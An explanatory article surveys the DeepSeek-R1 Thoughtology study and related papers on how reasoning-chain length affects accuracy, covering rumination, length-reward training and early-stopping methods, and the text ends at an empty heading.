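# How long DeepSeek-R1 should reason: the Thoughtology findings of Sara Vera Marjanović and colleagues

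## The study, the model and the structure of its reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Before it answers a question, it writes out a long chain of reasoning that users can read, with many checks and second attempts. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) examined what this reasoning contains, how long it runs and whether the length helps. The first finding in their abstract is that reasoning length has a "sweet spot". On a given maths problem, the model's accuracy rises with the length of its reasoning up to a point, and then falls.

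A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Providers charge by the token, and researchers measure length in tokens. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working, called a reasoning chain, before its answer. (Thoughtology also calls a chain a "thought", hence its title.) The chain matters because the model computes each new token from all the text before it, so later steps can use intermediate results already written in the chain.

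Test-time scaling means improving a model's answers by using more computation when the model is run, rather than during training. The extra computation can produce longer reasoning chains or more of them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced the reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024, brought the idea to wide notice. It reported that o1's accuracy kept improving with "more time spent thinking". On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, o1 averaged 74% with one chain per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 chains raised the score to 83%, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 chains raised it to 93%. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that does not write a reasoning chain before answering, averaged 12%.

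Nobody outside OpenAI could read o1's raw chains of thought, because OpenAI hid them and showed users a summary generated by the model. OpenAI wanted to monitor the chains for signs of manipulation. It believed this required leaving them untrained for good behaviour, and it did not want to show users such unpolished text. It also cited competitive advantage.

DeepSeek left the model's reasoning chains visible and released its weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. Any company with enough hardware could therefore host DeepSeek-R1, and the Thoughtology team queried it through one such host, Together. In most experiments, they did not limit the length of the chains. They had no chains from o1 for comparison, which they list among the study's limitations.

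### How DeepSeek trained the model

DeepSeek first built a precursor called R1-Zero, and its training shows most clearly where the long chains came from. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a general language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, a program scored them, and training made high-scoring attempts more likely. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compared each attempt's score with the average of its group of 16, so an attempt counted as good only if it scored above that average.

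On maths problems, the score had two equally weighted parts: whether the final answer was correct, and whether the response followed the required format, chiefly by placing the working between the prescribed tags. Length did not affect the score, so a chain that reached the right answer in 500 tokens scored the same as one that took 15,000. The only limit on length was a ceiling of 32,768 tokens per attempt, which DeepSeek doubled late in the run.

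The chains grew all the same, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME climbed from 15.6% to 77.9%. Length and accuracy both jumped when the ceiling went up. DeepSeek-AI takes this as the model learning by itself to use more thinking time. That may well be right, but two quantities that rise together in the course of training say little about whether, for the finished model and a particular problem, the longer of two chains is the better one. When Marjanović and colleagues began, DeepSeek had published no analysis of that question, and they give the gap as a reason for their own experiments. (DeepSeek's revised paper has an investigation of test-time scaling in its supplement. The peer-reviewed version, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025.)

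The reward does not depend on length, but the training formula, GRPO, may still affect how long the answers are. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points to a side effect of the formula, which divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. A long wrong answer is then penalised less per token than a short one, so training pushes the model towards long wrong answers. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones. The paper suggests that this may explain part of the growth in length that DeepSeek observed. It is hard to tell how far this applies to DeepSeek's own run, because the formula that DeepSeek-AI published does not include this division. If the effect was present, it would account for some of the link between long chains and wrong answers.

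R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning chains and was hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1, the company started over with thousands of example chains in a conversational, human-sounding style. It then ran a round of reinforcement learning with an added reward for the share of words in the intended language. After more training on examples, a last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Again, length was not part of the reward. When DeepSeek-AI trained the program that judges helpfulness, it kept preferred and rejected answers at comparable lengths so that the program would not learn to favour long ones. The company acknowledges in its paper that the finished model still shows "overthinking", or reasoning for longer than is useful, on simpler questions.

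Marjanović and colleagues warn that human-seeming habits such as the model's "Hmm" and "Wait" may owe much to the example chains DeepSeek selected and edited, and that DeepSeek disclosed little about those examples. The examples cannot fully explain these habits, since R1-Zero had none and its use of "wait" still rose suddenly during training.

### Who did the work

The study, including its findings on length, is the work of 17 authors, with Sara Vera Marjanović and Arkil Patel as joint first authors. Marjanović describes herself as a PhD fellow at the University of Copenhagen and at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. According to the paper's contribution statement, she helped design and implement all the experiments, analysed how the reasoning chains are built, and co-led the writing. Karolina Stańczak has the same credit for the experiments and the analysis. Patel ran most of the experiments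 on length and wrote the first version of the code. Amirhossein Kazemnejad designed and ran the length experiments that use multiplication problems. He also worked with Vaibhav Adlakha and Milad Aghajohari on training a model to keep to a token budget, a target length for its chain. Siva Reddy started the project.

Marjanović announced the preprint on Bluesky on 1 April 2025, and announced on 11 April that it was on arXiv. She presented it as a broad survey of the model's "capabilities, limitations, and behaviour", including its handling of visual, cultural and psycholinguistic tasks. Reasoning length is one of several topics, which also include safety and the handling of long documents. The journal version, Marjanovic, Patel and colleagues (2026), came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026. After submission, the team added a section to it in which they repeat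 some of the analyses on two later open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### The four stages of a chain

DeepSeek-R1 breaks its chains into paragraphs, but the breaks do not match the steps in its reasoning. The team therefore read chains by hand, looking for recurring patterns, and arrived at four stages. Their main example is a problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems: a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre; how many bolts does it take in total?

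The chain opens with the *problem definition*, which restates the task and ends with what must be found, here the total number of bolts. The *bloom cycle* comes next and is the first full attempt. It splits the problem into parts and reaches a first answer of 3 (half of 2 is 1, and 2 plus 1 is 3), where a person would stop.

The model next goes through what the team calls *reconstruction cycles*, in which it reconsiders parts of its first attempt. In one, it checks whether "that much" refers to the blue fibre. In the next, it looks for another way to read "half that much" and finds none. In a third, it considers whether the white fibre might be half of the total, but rejects this on grammatical grounds. All three cycles give 3. The model then reaches its *final decision*, where it states its confidence and gives the answer, 3.

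On harder problems the reconstruction cycles differ more from one another. The team shows a chain for the question of how many ways 8 people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas insist on sitting together. The chain first treats the trio as one block, which leaves six units to seat in 5! = 120 ways, then multiplies by the 6 possible orders within the block and gets the correct answer, 720. A later cycle fixes Pierre's seat and gets 240, which is the number of seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. From then on the chain goes back and forth. Cycle 13 gets 240 again, cycle 18 starts on a formula and drops it, and cycle 20 sets the problem up afresh and gets 480.

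The team uses "re-bloom" for a cycle that follows a new approach to its end. Re-blooms tend to be long, while short cycles mostly revisit an earlier approach or abandon a new one partway. On maths problems, the bloom cycle is usually the longest and later cycles get shorter, except for a longer one about every fifth cycle. This pattern varies a great deal between chains.

To see how chains divide their length among the stages, the team collected 400 of them, 100 from each of four tasks:

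- maths problems
- questions that come with a correct, false or irrelevant passage of text
- grammatically confusing sentences
- requests for harmful information

GPT-4o marked the start and end of each stage, following written rules and three hand-marked examples, and the authors inspected its labels. Problem definition and final decision took about the same number of tokens across tasks. The bloom cycle was shorter on questions with passages. Most of the difference in length between long and short chains came from reconstruction, in which DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly goes back over an answer it already has.

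GPT-4o's labels are good evidence of how tokens are distributed within chains, but weaker evidence that chains have four stages. Its instructions stated that every chain has exactly one definition, one bloom and one final decision, so the labels were bound to show that pattern. The paper also gives no figure for how often GPT-4o's boundaries would match a human reader's.

The later models are a better test of whether the pattern is general. Qwen3's chains on a set of competition-style maths problems have the same stages and interjections, with a longer bloom, and most of their tokens again go to reconstruction. The chains of gpt-oss don't follow this pattern. On an exercise to sum three values of a simple function, Qwen3 finds the answer, 14/3, and then recomputes all three values, whereas gpt-oss works out each value once, adds them and stops. Some reasoning models evidently recheck their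 work at length, but a model can reason in writing without doing so.

### Rumination

Marjanović and colleagues call a chain's repeated re-examination of the same idea *rumination*, after the way a cow chews its cud. The chain for the robe problem contains a mild case. A more extreme case occurs in a problem about Carla, who is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When the download is 40% complete, her computer restarts for 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. The bloom cycle reaches the right answer of 160 minutes by adding the 40 minutes lost, 20 for the restart and 100 for the full download. Later cycles repeatedly return to whether she might resume from where she left off, although the question states that she starts from the beginning.

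The team measured rumination in two ways. The first is the share of five-word sequences in a chain that are repeats, which picks up word-for-word repetition. The second is the variety of the chain's vocabulary, which they compute as a normalised entropy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{H}{\log_2 N}, \qquad H = \sum_{\text{different words}} \frac{k}{N}\,\log_2 \frac{N}{k}$$

Here *N* is the number of words in the chain and *k* is the number of times a given word occurs in it; the sum has one term for each different word. *H* is the entropy of the word frequencies, which is high when many different words occur about equally often. The divisor, log₂ *N*, is the largest value *H* can take in a text of *N* words. A lower score means more repetition. A four-word text scores 1 if all four words are different, 0.5 if two words occur twice each, and 0 if one word occurs four times.

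As maths problems got harder, the share of repeated sequences rose and the variety of words fell, so both measures indicate more rumination. Some of that trend would probably appear without any rumination, because DeepSeek-R1 writes more on harder problems, and a longer text on one subject has to reuse its words. Dividing by log₂ *N* keeps the score between 0 and 1 but does not remove this effect. Neither measure distinguishes a pointless recheck from a useful one that happens to quote the question again, and both can miss a recheck in new words. Across the four tasks, though, those with long reconstruction did not always have high rates of repetition, which is some evidence that the measures pick up more than length.

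Going over an answer again can be reasonable. The team compares the cycles to self-consistency, in which a model solves the same problem many times and the most common answer is chosen, as with o1's 64 chains. That technique works because the attempts differ. Ruminating cycles resemble one another, sometimes word for word, so they add little independent evidence. The model's stated confidence is also a poor guide, since it may call an answer certain and reopen it a line later. The team could not establish what determines the number of cycles, or how the model arrives at a final answer when its cycles have produced several, as with the seating problem.

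## How accuracy changes with the length of reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 spends most of a long reasoning chain revisiting earlier work. Marjanović and colleagues tested whether the extra tokens make its answers more accurate by running the model many times on the same problems and comparing its shorter attempts with its longer ones.

Marjanović and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 two tasks: the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME (AIME-24) and multiplication of two numbers of equal length. They collected 50 reasoning chains for each AIME problem. For multiplication, they used 40 pairs of numbers of each size and collected 6 chains per pair. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to 1.0 so that repeated attempts would differ, and they capped chains at 32,000 tokens. They marked each chain right or wrong by its final answer alone, sorted the chains into five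 bins by length, and calculated the share of right answers in each bin.

### The rise, the peak and the fall

On many of the AIME problems, accuracy rose with length, reached a maximum and then fell. The pattern was clearer on some problems than on others. Chains for one problem can be far longer than chains for another, so to combine the 30 problems the team put each problem's chains on a scale from 0 to 1:

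$$x = \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

Here *L* is the length of a chain, and *L*min and *L*max are the lengths of the shortest and longest chains for the same problem. The team divided this scale into bins and averaged the problems' accuracies in each bin. The combined curve also rises to a peak and then falls.

In multiplication, the effect of reasoning length depended on the size of the numbers. The model was always right up to 6×6 digits, however long it reasoned, and almost always wrong above 12×12. From 7×7 to 11×11, accuracy rose to a peak and then dropped considerably for very long chains. Six chains per pair of numbers are too few to draw a curve for each pair, so the bins for each size mix 40 different products, some easier than others. The AIME curves are less affected by this mixing.

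Length seems to matter only on questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found the same thing with three small Qwen3 models. They collected 64 reasoning chains per question on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, and grouped the questions by how often the model got them right. On questions it got right between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct chains, or slightly below it, and fell on both sides. Accuracy stayed high at almost every length on easier questions and low on harder ones. Two Gemma models and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gave broadly similar curves, though the pattern was clearer in some than in others.

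The counts in the paper imply that this peak in the middle group is based on only 20 to 82 questions, depending on the model and the benchmark, because most questions were easy for the models. The peak's position also depends partly on how He and colleagues measured length. For each question, they calculated how far each chain's length was from the average length of the right chains, in units of the right chains' spread. Right chains therefore cluster around zero, and accuracy will peak there whenever the wrong chains are more scattered. Some of the flatness elsewhere arises because no bin can have a much higher accuracy than the others when a model is right 98% of the time.

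Marjanović and colleagues later repeated the AIME-24 analysis on two much larger models, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss. In both, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell as the reasoning chains grew longer. The gpt-oss chains lack the repeated rechecking seen in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, so this rumination can't be the whole reason long chains do worse.

### Whether length causes the errors

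Comparing chains on the same problem is a good design because it holds difficulty fixed. But the model determined how long each chain was, and trouble solving a problem can make it continue. A chain may therefore be long because it has gone wrong, and stopping it earlier might not have helped. This alone could make accuracy fall after the peak, even if additional reasoning never did any harm.

The bins are also small. Fifty chains in five bins is ten per bin on average, and if the true accuracy is 50%, the accuracy measured from ten chains will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. Even if length had no effect, the most accurate of five equal-sized bins would be one of the middle three 60% of the time by chance. A peak on any single problem is therefore weak evidence, and the case for a general pattern depends on the combined curve.

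The combined curve has a weakness of its own, because one unusual chain can set the scale for a whole problem. If a problem has 49 chains of between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens and one of 31,000, all 49 land in the lowest fifth of the scale, the next three bins are empty, and the top bin's accuracy is either 0% or 100%, depending on a single answer. If many problems look like this, different bins average over different sets of problems, and difficulty can influence the curve again.

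Marjanović and colleagues do not explain how they scored chains that reached the 32,000-token cap. If they marked a chain wrong because it ran out of room before giving an answer, the longest bins would include failures caused by the cap rather than the reasoning.

One remedy is to change the length on purpose. He and colleagues trained the smallest of their Qwen3 models with a reward for right answers and a penalty for length. Its chains became shorter at every level of difficulty, and its accuracy rose on a notable share of the partly solvable questions. This is consistent with the idea that the longer chains had been lowering accuracy. But the reward also trained the model to answer correctly, which could explain some or all of the improvement.

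### Average lengths of right and wrong chains

Marjanović and colleagues support their curves with a simpler comparison. DeepSeek-R1's incorrect reasoning chains were longer on average than its correct ones on AIME-24, MATH-500 and GSM8K. The computer scientist Alex Dimakis first noticed this for AIME-24. Qwen3 and gpt-oss showed the same difference on AIME-24 and MATH-500.

For AIME-24 the team again had 50 chains per problem, so the problem-by-problem curves provide a check. For MATH-500 and GSM8K they collected only one chain per problem, which means that the right chains and the wrong chains come from different problems. An invented case shows how misleading this can be. Take an easy problem that a model gets right 90% of the time, always using 3,000 tokens, and a hard one that it gets right 20% of the time, always using 12,000. With 100 chains for each:

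| | Easy problem (3,000 tokens) | Hard problem (12,000 tokens) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right chains | 90 | 20 | about 4,600 |
| Wrong chains | 10 | 80 | 11,000 |

Chains that end in wrong answers are more than twice as long on average as those that end in correct ones, although length has no effect on accuracy within either problem. The difference arises because hard problems produce both longer chains and more errors.

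The team's figures on rumination have the same limitation. Wrong chains contained a higher share of repeated five-word sequences than right chains, which the team calls "some evidence" that rumination goes with lower accuracy. But the wrong chains were also longer, and longer texts contain more repetition.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled for question difficulty when comparing chain length with accuracy. They collected 16 chains per question from each of ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, on 300 competition maths problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. They dropped questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. From each chain's length and correctness, they subtracted the averages for its question, then correlated the remainders. For most models, the shorter chains on a question were more often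 right. Chains with a larger share of text spent checking earlier work also did worse in most models, though the opposite was true for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on maths.

This correlation is better evidence than the raw averages that long chains tend to be wrong. It does not show that accuracy peaks at some length, because it measures a straight-line trend, and a rise followed by a fall can appear as a weak correlation in either direction. The link between length and error was most consistent on the harder maths problems. Results on easier problems were mixed, and some of the DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer chains.

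### Never finding the answer, or finding it and losing it

Marjanović and colleagues suggest two reasons why very long reasoning chains fail. In some, the model starts with a wrong approach and keeps trying until it gives up. In others, it reaches the right answer, but when checking it, wrongly concludes that it made a mistake and ends with a different answer.

Marjanović and colleagues illustrate the wrong path with an AIME problem about a triangle. A row of eight circles of radius 34 fits inside the triangle along one side, and so does a row of 2,024 circles of radius 1. The task is to find the radius of the largest circle that fits in the triangle. DeepSeek-R1 considers 35, then 54, and tries combining the numbers in the question in ways that have no geometrical basis. It finally answers 541, which it admits is a guess. The correct answer is 197. The length of the reasoning did not cause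 this error, since the model would also have been wrong if it had stopped earlier.

In the round-table seating chain, the model moved from the correct answer, 720, to 240 and 480, but the paper does not show its final answer. It does show the full chain for multiplying 420,107,355 by 931,062,128. The model reaches the correct product, 391,146,047,934,751,440, and notes that it has 18 digits, as expected. It then checks the result by adding two partial products, but misaligns them and ends by writing the digits of one after those of the other. The model would have been right if it had stopped before this check, but its final answer has 21 digits, which is impossible for the product of two nine-digit numbers.

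Long chains may fail because the model never finds the answer, in which case their length is a symptom of the failure. The model may also find the answer and then abandon it, which would make the extra reasoning a cause of the error. The final answer can't distinguish between these explanations, so we have to check what the model would have answered at earlier points in the chain.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They split each finished chain into steps at its line breaks. They then cut the chain off after each step, added a sentence to the effect that the answer had suddenly become clear, and had the model complete it with an answer. Another model extracted each answer for comparison with the answer key. They counted a chain as harmful overthinking if its answer was right at some point but wrong at the end.

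On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3 scored 25.0% with no reasoning and 58.3% with its full chains. If each chain had stopped at the first point where the model would have answered correctly when forced to answer, the score would have been 91.7%, with an average of 30 steps instead of 373. A third of the chains therefore reached a right answer but ended on a wrong one. Another model, InternS1, went from 38.9% to 72.2% on the same test.

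These gains are an upper bound on what better stopping could achieve. As Caldarella and colleagues point out, applying the stopping rule requires already having the answer key. The rule also counts lucky guesses, because it checks the model's answer after every step, often hundreds of times, and accepts a single match. On a question with four options, five independent random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing matters much less there. But a model that wavers between a few plausible answers may still pass through the right one without a good reason to prefer it.

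Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most in multiple-choice questions, which have few possible answers, but they found more harmful overthinking on questions with free-form answers. On benchmarks that combine images and text, the rate was 11% for multiple-choice questions and 24% for free-form ones, and their text-only tests showed a difference in the same direction. This is a good reply to the charge of blind guessing. It is less convincing against wavering, because a model can also waver between answers it has generated itself on a free-form question. The two formats also used different questions, and the free-form ones may have been harder.

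A stopping rule that did not use the answer key gave no such gain. Caldarella and colleagues stopped image-and-text models once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps, and average accuracy fell slightly, from 66.5% to 64.3%. Models do sometimes abandon right answers as they keep reasoning, but an answer that stays the same for a few steps is evidently not a reliable sign that the model should stop.

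### Failed steps

If both explanations are partly right, the number of tokens in a chain may matter less than what those tokens contain. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each chain into a diagram of its steps and mark those that belonged to abandoned attempts. They then calculated the share of failed steps:

$$\text{failed-step fraction} = \frac{\text{steps in abandoned attempts}}{\text{all steps}}$$

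A step counts as failed if the model later abandons that line of reasoning, whether or not the step itself contains a mistake. Among chains answering the same question, those with a higher share of failed steps were more often wrong. This held for all ten models on both the maths and the science questions, while the link between length and accuracy was less consistent.

The share of failed steps was also useful for choosing between finished chains. The team collected 64 chains for each problem of the 2025 AIME and picked the one with the smallest share, which raised accuracy by about 5 to 13 percentage points over a random pick. Picking the shortest chain usually helped less, and for gpt-oss-120b it did not help at all. Because choosing among finished chains changes nothing inside them, this result shows that the share of failed steps predicts errors well but doesn't establish that failed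 steps cause them, although Feng and colleagues describe it as causal evidence.

Their editing experiment tests whether abandoned attempts cause lower accuracy. They took 80 of DeepSeek-R1's wrong chains on the maths problems, cut each one just after an abandoned attempt, and had the model continue from there eight times. They then deleted the abandoned attempt and had the model continue from what remained. Deleting the first abandoned attempt in a chain raised accuracy from 20.9% to 29.4%, and deleting the last raised it from 9.7% to 23.8%. An abandoned approach apparently still influences the model's later reasoning.

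Deletion also shortens the text, and the team did not test deleting equally long passages of sound reasoning. However, one result suggests that length is not the main problem. Removing the first abandoned attempt from gpt-oss-120b's chains raised accuracy from 28.1% to 36.4%, but replacing it with a brief summary raised accuracy only to 29.5%. With DeepSeek-R1, a summary kept most of the benefit of deletion, so the two models may differ.

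The experiment supports the claim that abandoned work makes it harder for the model to recover in chains that go wrong, but not the broader claim that long reasoning causes errors. Feng and colleagues edited only chains that had ended in a wrong answer. In a chain that reached a correct answer, a failed attempt may have ruled out a bad approach, and deleting it could make the result worse.

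## What long reasoning costs and whether its length can be controlled

Controlling the length of reasoning chains from outside is one way to test whether length itself causes errors. This also shows how many of the tokens a user pays for affect the answer. Marjanović and colleagues tried three ways of imposing a token budget: cutting chains off, asking for a length in the prompt, and training a model to keep to the budget.

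### Cutting chains off

The team capped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains on GSM8K at 64, 256, 512, 768 or 1,024 tokens, using a procedure from the s1 study. If a chain was unfinished at the limit, they closed it, added the words "The answer is" and let the model write up to 16 more tokens. They left shorter chains unchanged.

Without these limits, the chains averaged 1,388 tokens. The team could remove nearly half of the output with little loss of accuracy. This is plausible because, on a problem as short as the one about the robe, cutting the chain at 700 tokens would mostly remove rechecks.

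The team set the reasoning length directly, so the test is good evidence that much of the reasoning on easy problems is wasted. The team reports that accuracy held up under the limits but not that it improved, so the test isn't evidence that the extra reasoning does harm. Problems this easy leave little room for accuracy to improve.

On harder problems, the same treatment lowers accuracy substantially. In *SmartThinker*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) cut off the chains of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A limit of about 4,000 tokens lowered its accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 35.0% to 10.8%, as expected given that its uncut chains there averaged 14,829 tokens. But accuracy on MATH-500 also fell, from 92.3% to 72.5%, even though the average uncut chain fit just within the limit. Some problems need much longer chains than the average, and a single limit for all problems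 reduces accuracy most on those.

### Asking for a length

For AIME-24, Marjanović and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a budget of between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens in the prompt. They told the model to finish within 100 tokens of the budget, take the budget "very seriously" and keep track of it.

DeepSeek-R1 used about 8,000 tokens regardless of the length requested in the prompt. Raising the request from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens made its reasoning chains about 20% longer, and raising it from 2,000 to 32,000 added only another 5%. Two other wordings of the prompt gave the same pattern.

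Only one reasoning chain mentioned the token budget. The prompt requested 16,000 tokens for a problem that involved counting the intersections of two curves built from sines and cosines. Partway through, the model gave the limit as a reason to look for another approach. It eventually answered 16, but the correct answer is 385.

Accuracy was not related to the requested budget either, but this is weak evidence about the effect of length, because the length of the reasoning barely changed. It is not very surprising that the model did not keep to the budgets, since DeepSeek's training reward ignored length and so gave the model no incentive to follow such requests.

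### Training for a length

The team next tested whether a different reward could teach a model to keep to a budget. To the two parts of DeepSeek's original reward, for format and correctness, they added a length reward:

$$R' = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correctness}} + \lambda R_{\text{length}}, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

They tried two versions of the length reward. *MaxLength* gives 1 point if the response is shorter than the budget *L*, and 0 otherwise. *MaxDiff* gives 1 point if the response is within 100 tokens of *L*, on either side, and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 300 tokens, they work out as follows:

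| Length of chain | MaxLength | MaxDiff |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 1 | 0 |
| 250 tokens | 1 | 1 |
| 320 tokens | 0 | 1 |
| 450 tokens | 0 | 0 |

The team used the 3-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 rather than retraining DeepSeek-R1. They trained it with GRPO, the algorithm also used for R1-Zero. The task was CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the target is 15, one solution is 4 × 3 + 5 − 2.

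Training ran for 900 steps, or 1,300 with MaxDiff. The team started MaxDiff with a tolerance of 600 tokens and narrowed it to 100 over the first 1,000 steps, so that the model could learn the game before it had to be precise about length. They also trained one model with the original reward, and another with a budget in the prompt but no reward for keeping to it.

Only MaxDiff produced chains that followed the budget. MaxLength produced very short chains, probably because the model could earn the length reward while ignoring the budget in the prompt. In the table, a 40-token chain earns the full 1 point for length, and it would under any larger budget too. If format and correctness are also worth 1 point each, a wrong answer in 40 tokens scores as much as a right answer in 320.

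With the MaxDiff reward, accuracy rose as the budget grew, but it stayed below that of the model trained with the original reward, even though the MaxDiff model was trained for 400 more steps. The team concludes that there may be a trade-off between keeping to a budget and answering correctly.

In one of their examples, a trained model has about 300 tokens to make 18 from 73, 91 and 36. It first tries (73 − 91) + 36, which is correct, but miscalculates the result as 28. It then finds (36 + 73) − 91, verifies it twice, writes that it has stayed within 300 tokens, and verifies it again. The team interprets the remark as awareness of token use. That may be right, but the reward does not check such remarks, so a model could learn to write them without tracking its token use. The repeated checks also suggest that some of the length is padding.

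This was a proof of concept, with one small model, one game and one value of λ. It shows that a model can learn from a reward to follow a budget, but the loss of accuracy could be quite different in a larger model or with a better reward.

### More precise budgets

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, achieved closer control with a penalty that grows with the size of the miss. For a response of *n* tokens, their reward is

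$$R = C - \alpha\,|n - L|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003$$

where *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Missing the budget by 100 tokens costs 0.03 points and missing it by 1,000 costs 0.3, so the model always gains by coming closer. MaxDiff, by contrast, treats a miss of 101 tokens exactly like a miss of 10,000.

They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters for 700 steps on maths problems, with a budget of 100 to 4,000 tokens stated in each prompt. On maths tests, the average length of its responses was within about 3% of the requested length. Responses that were too long partly offset those that were too short, so the typical error of a single response (the root mean square) was larger, at 18%. Further training reduced it to 10%. On tasks outside maths, the average length was off by 20% to 40%.

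For users who only want a maximum, they continued the training for 120 steps with another reward:

$$R = C \times \text{clip}\big(\alpha(L - n) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. This reward multiplies its factors, whereas MaxLength adds its terms, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however short it is. A right answer gets a reward of 0.5 if it uses exactly the budget, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer. The resulting model matched the accuracy of a version trained without budgets, and the model trained for exact lengths was about 1% behind. These results suggest that controlling length does not have to reduce accuracy, as it did on CountDown.

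L1's accuracy kept rising with its token budget. But the largest budget in the main tests was 3,600 tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek-R1 typically used on an AIME problem, so the experiment covers little of the range where accuracy might fall. Aggarwal and Welleck also found that words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones.

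At least one company has used the method to train a model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a reasoning model from the South Korean company Naver, describes training with both L1 rewards and budgets of up to 16,384 tokens.

### Estimating the best length

A user who can set a budget still has to know what it should be. Hu and colleagues tried to have the training procedure work this out for each problem. Their method, SmartThinker, has the model attempt a problem eight times and compares the lengths of all the chains with the lengths of the right ones. If both follow a bell curve, and the right chains are less spread out, accuracy peaks at

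$$L^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{all}}^2\,\mu_{\text{right}} - \sigma_{\text{right}}^2\,\mu_{\text{all}}}{\sigma_{\text{all}}^2 - \sigma_{\text{right}}^2}$$

where μ is the average length and σ the standard deviation. Suppose that all chains average 8,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 3,000, and the right ones average 7,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000. The estimated best length is then 6,200 tokens. It lies below both averages, because the right chains are shorter than the rest. If the right chains are more spread out than the whole group, the formula has no peak to find, and the method falls back on the shortest chain.

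The reward penalises only correct chains longer than *L**. It also adjusts the penalty so that a correct chain never scores below its group's average, because a below-average score would teach the model to avoid that chain.

Across three small models, SmartThinker shortened the average response by 36% to 48%, while average accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points. The reductions in length are large and consistent, but the gains in accuracy are much less certain. The biggest gain, from 35.0% to 40.8% on the 2025 AIME, comes from four attempts at each of 30 problems, so it amounts to 49 right answers instead of 42.

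The method assumes that each problem has a best reasoning length, but its token savings do little to confirm this. Eight chains give a rough estimate of that length at best, and the authors acknowledge that the bell curves are "highly idealized". They also tried a version that lengthened short correct chains towards *L** as well as shortening long ones. On the smallest model, its average accuracy was 60.2%, against 61.9% for the standard version. The difference is small, but it doesn't support the idea that a chain can be too short even when it reaches the right answer.

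### Deciding when to stop

Other methods leave the model unchanged and try to end its reasoning at a good moment. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured how much such methods could achieve. They collected 16 reasoning chains from each of six models on 963 questions in maths, science and programming. They cut every chain at intervals of roughly 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut.

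On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after a chain first reached its highest measured accuracy. By the end of the chain, accuracy was 9.0 percentage points below that peak. A larger share of tokens after the peak did not necessarily mean a larger drop in accuracy. On MATH-500, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak, but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 61.4% came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 17.0 points.

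Some of the measured fall is probably due to chance, as with the forced answers that Caldarella and colleagues collected. Sixteen answers give only a rough estimate of accuracy at each cut, and the peak is the highest of many such estimates. If a model's true accuracy stayed at 50% throughout a chain with 32 cuts, the highest estimate would typically be about 75%, and accuracy would appear to fall by 25 percentage points.

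Guan and colleagues also calculated how well three kinds of stopping method could perform if each made the best possible choices. The full reasoning chains reached the right answer 72.3% of the time.

| Method | What it chooses | Tokens needed to match full chains | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Whether to reason at all on a question | 71.4% | about 73% |
| Fixed budget | One limit for each question | 35.0% | about 76% |
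| Early exit | A stopping point for each chain | 14.2% | about 81% |

The fixed-budget row comes close to a direct test of the sweet spot, because it cuts reasoning off at one limit per question. It is also less affected by chance than the early-exit row, because each limit's accuracy is based on 256 answers (16 from each of 16 chains). Choosing the best limit for every question would raise accuracy by about 4 points, a real but modest gain that requires knowing the correct answers.

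Practical methods have to work without one. Guan and colleagues tested one public method of each of the three kinds, and none reached its limit. Part of the difficulty is that chains differ even when the same model answers the same question. The share of tokens after the high point differed by 20 percentage points on average between two such chains, so a stopping point that suits one may be wrong for the other.

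### Effort settings in commercial models

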